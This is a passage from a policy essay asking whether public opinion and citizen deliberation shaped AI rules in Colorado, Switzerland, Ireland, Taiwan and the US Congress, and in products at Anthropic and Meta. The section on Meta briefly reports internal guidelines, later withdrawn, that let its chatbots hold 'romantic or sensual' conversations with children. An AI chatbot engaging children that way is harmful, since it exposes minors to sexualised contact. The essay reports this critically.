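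Senators introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 law | Working group's plan | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | No | No |
| Risk policy and impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Tell people that AI is involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
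| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Challenge the decision | Right to appeal | Human review where "commercially reasonable" | Right to request meaningful human review |
| Time to fix a violation before penalties | None | 90 days | 60 days, until 2030 |

The new law lets people find out about a bad decision and contest it, but it no longer requires companies to check for discrimination in advance. This leaves much of the work to the person who was turned down. A job applicant rejected by a program can ask for a human to review the decision, but she can't see that the program also rejected most other applicants of her age.

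The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's (2026) plan excluded tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a human to review. But an employer who reads such a tool's summary of 400 applications may never see what the summary omitted.

### Did the deliberative poll leave a trace?

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its poll on the 2024 law in October 2025, the same month the governor's group started work.

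There is no visible sign that the poll influenced the outcome. On 5 May 2026 a Senate committee heard 23 witnesses on the replacement bill, 21 of whom represented organisations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists nobody from the Stanford lab. Members of the working group may have read the results privately, or a legislator may have received them in writing, but nobody publicly credited the poll.

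Parts of Colorado's new law resemble what people tend to ask for when they deliberate, such as being told about an AI system and having a human check its decisions, but there is no sign that the poll caused this. The 2024 law already provided for notice and an appeal, more than a year before the poll. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also described access to the decision and a chance to correct it as his own "core values".

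On another point, Colorado's law moved away from public opinion. Most people in the University of Maryland's surveys wanted AI systems that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Colorado had never required such a test, and in 2026 it dropped even its requirement that companies assess their own systems.

Organised groups on both sides shaped the law, not only industry. The ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition and a teachers' union, which represent people whom these systems might harm, all testified for the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce was still asking for amendments, though its president was pleased that the plan created no new right for individuals to sue. People without an organisation had to hope that one of these groups shared their views.

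The same pattern continued when the state's attorney general began writing detailed rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledges that the October draft took up several points the Chamber had made in September. This suggests that officials do respond to comments, at least from groups that can afford lawyers. Crenshaw still wanted at least a year's grace before the rules applied, while EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

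### What followed the assemblies

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 has so far reached only the first degree. The government had chosen its approach nine months before the members met. According to Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland Outlines Regulatory Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, it decided against a general AI law and chose instead to adjust the rules for each sector and ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. EPFL, which hosted the assembly, calls the proposals a "working basis" for political reflection and promises to explore how to use them.

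This result is unsurprising, because no government commissioned the assembly. A university had invited the 40 participants, and the Swiss authorities, who had not promised them a reply, could ignore them with little consequence. Ireland's government hadn't convened the country's jury on AI in health care either. Ireland has since been preparing a national AI Office, but that is a general body rather than the health regulator the jury wanted, and European law required the country to have authorities for AI anyway.

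In Ireland, assemblies of citizens preceded the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018. In December 2025 the Irish parliament's committee on AI asked for a national assembly on AI and digital technology, one of 85 recommendations reported by the broadcaster RTÉ. It asked again in June 2026. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI would transform every part of the economy.

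Instead, the government planned a Cabinet committee on AI in October, chaired by the prime minister, Micheál Martin. The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reports that he also announced a forum on AI's effects at work, the public's most distinctive worry, while urging critics to focus on the positives. In early November Geoghegan, whose party is in the governing coalition, was still proposing an assembly, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). Eleven months after a committee of elected politicians asked the government to consult citizens, no assembly had been set up.

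Taiwan offers the best case that public views influenced policy. In March 2024, when scammers were using fake celebrity advertisements to cheat people out of their savings, its digital ministry worked with Stanford on a deliberative poll of about 450 citizens about using AI to protect the integrity of online information. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who is paying for advertisements and act against scams. Audrey Tang, the digital minister during the poll, credits the citizens with much of the law.

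Tang's account is plausible because a ministry with power over the subject asked the question, the question was narrow, and the law followed within four months. But Taiwan had already placed duties on platforms over investment scam advertisements in 2023, so the government was heading this way before the deliberation. Tang also helped to run the process, and so has a reason to think it mattered. The citizens probably gave the government the confidence to go further and faster, by providing evidence that a cross-section of the country would support strict rules on platforms.

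### What Anthropic changed

The clearest example of a company changing something because of public views is very small. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft one. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

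The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used. Both did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

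The second model shows what would have happened without public input, which is usually hard to find out. The experiment therefore demonstrates that public input can change how a model behaves. These were research models, so it doesn't show that the input changed any product.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, based on this experiment. A company naming the source of a change is about the best evidence of influence available, but this was one principle among dozens, and adopting it required no sacrifice from Anthropic. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, written by its staff, that explains the values it wants Claude to have. This makes the contribution of any single principle hard to find.

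As in Meta's forums, the question covered how a chatbot should behave, but not how powerful a model the company should build or whether to release one.

### What Meta's forums altered

Meta's forums are harder to assess, because outsiders mostly have to compare the forums' conclusions with what Meta did next.

In January 2025 Meta announced that its assistant would remember details about people and that they could delete these memories. This matches the condition that participants in the 2023 forum had favoured, that users know about the memory and can delete it. But OpenAI had given ChatGPT a similar memory, also with a delete option, almost a year earlier without holding a forum on it. Meta may have been copying a competitor or doing what any cautious designer would do.

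Other decisions fit the forum's conclusions less well. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. It told users in advance, which met half of the condition participants set, but in most countries users could opt out only by not using the assistant.

The contrast is sharpest on romance. Most participants in 2023 didn't want chatbots to be romantic partners, even for adults. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. After senators demanded an investigation, Meta announced new limits on what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers.

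Meta had learned in detail from a deliberative forum what people in four countries would accept, but it changed its rules within days in response to a news story. Where its interests differed from the public's, the threat of scandal seems to have influenced Meta more than the forum did. Forums can still be useful, because a company may use one to avoid mistakes that the public then never hears about.

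### The fight over state laws

Many US rules on AI come from the states, so a federal law overriding them, known as pre-emption, would undo much of what the public has obtained. In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, which makes the result look like a stronger response to public opinion than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the ban, voted to remove it once he was sure to lose. A few Republicans had decided the outcome. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists, then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

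Public concern probably mattered here, mostly through its influence on state officials. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. They answer to voters, and they talked about harms that voters recognise, such as deepfakes and the exploitation of children. They were also defending their own power, which they would have done regardless of public opinion on AI. The episode is good evidence that worries about children can block a law, but weaker evidence that worries about AI in general can.

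After that defeat, another attempt to pass the ban, as part of a defence bill, failed in December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration published a plan for a national law, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes.

Colorado's 2024 law was an early target. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit* that forcing companies to prevent unintended racial or sexual disparities is itself unconstitutional discrimination. By the end of the month a judge had paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s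 xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

The working group's plan came three weeks before the suit, so the suit can't have caused it. But the suit gave legislators another reason to pass the plan quickly, and the new law drops the duty that the Justice Department attacked. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI's challenge could still delay the replacement, which is due to take effect in January 2027. A lawsuit doesn't need the votes of the 99 senators, and the judges who hear it don't have to follow public opinion.

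### AI in the 2026 midterms

Elections give the public a more direct say. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres before the November election, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The candidates probably thought voters cared about these issues, since politicians usually spend advertising money on subjects they think matter to voters.

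There is less evidence that AI changed how people voted. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI seems to have been decisive only in some local contests and ballot measures. This fits the earlier polls, in which few voters called AI a top issue and many trusted neither party on it. People who think both parties would handle AI badly have no reason to choose between them on that issue.

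Transformer also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups favouring AI safety did well. Voters may have punished candidates for their industry backing, but when one party wins by a wide margin, any group that mostly backed its candidates will also look successful. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar candidates from the same party with and without industry backing.

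The results could affect policy even if AI decided few votes. A legislator who doesn't know which issue made a colleague lose her seat may decide not to take a risk on AI. According to Transformer, strong federal legislation has become much more likely. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and President Trump, who has tried to override state AI laws, can veto what it passes.

### Whose harms lawmakers acted on

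Legislators have been most willing to act on harms that the public and experts agree about, such as bias and false information. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a study of Colorado's AI bills, counts three state laws against deepfakes, covering harassment, political advertising and sexual images. It finds that successful bills tended to address specific harms with identifiable victims and to build on existing law. Bills that threatened organised business interests tended to fail. By early 2026 the state had rejected three attempts to regulate pricing by algorithm, one by the governor's veto.

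Popular concern doesn't translate evenly into law, partly because some harms have identifiable victims and few corporate defenders. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video can testify to a committee, and hardly any company will defend the video. If chatbots keep some children from learning to think for themselves, nobody can identify which children were affected.

Wide concern about a risk isn't enough to get laws passed. The public and experts both worry about privacy, yet in 2026 Colorado's legislators shelved all three bills that would have limited police access to data that could identify people, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

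The public worries far more than experts about AI's effects on jobs and human connection, and lawmakers have paid more attention to human connection. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and Colorado passed one on conversational AI in 2026. Both mainly aim to protect children and people at risk of suicide, not friendship in general. On jobs, governments have mostly offered forums and retraining. Legislatures don't know how to save an occupation, which is harder than banning deepfakes, so the limited response may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than indifference.

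Experts have also influenced legislation. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and the new law follows much of what they recommended. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

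Polls showed wide support for both California bills, so public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. The experts' report and the weaker duties it made acceptable are a better explanation. Public concern may have made it likely that some law would pass, but experts and companies had far more say over what was in it.

### What being ignored does to trust

Most people don't expect governments to act on public views. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. In Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), Coloradans estimated that their officials do what the majority wants 32% of the time.

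Aaronson and Moreno argue that unresponsive consultations on AI are unlikely to build trust. This is plausible, but they studied what governments did, without measuring people's trust before or after the consultations. The survey figures don't prove it either, since being ignored may make people distrust governments, but people who already distrust governments may also expect to be ignored.

An experiment in Belgium gives better evidence. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) gave 3,102 people different accounts of how a government had reached a decision. Some read that politicians had decided alone, and others that a randomly chosen group of citizens had first made recommendations. People supported the government more when it followed the recommendations than when politicians decided alone, and less when it rejected them.

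The experiment wasn't about AI, and people reading a short description may react differently from people who follow a real dispute. Most Swiss people have probably never heard of the Lausanne assembly, so its fate can't affect their trust in the government much. It could affect the trust of the 40 members more, because they gave up two weekends to take part. A national assembly in Ireland, with months of press coverage, would carry far more of the risk that van Dijk and Lefevere describe.

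Ignoring people may also make them harder to recruit next time. In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer (2026) concludes from cases in California, Kentucky and Colorado that Americans are ready to take part in well-designed deliberations. But few people invited to the Swiss assembly were willing to come, and those who stayed away had little reason to expect the government to act on the result.

Before asking citizens about AI, a government could say which decisions are still open, and afterwards it could explain each refusal. Australia's 2024 response came close to explaining its refusals. This would be a better response to the Belgian result than asking citizens only when the government already plans to agree with them, which might seem the best choice if it cared only about its popularity. Researchers could test whether a good explanation would undo the damage by adding one more account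 to the Belgian experiment, in which the government rejects the recommendations and gives its reasons.
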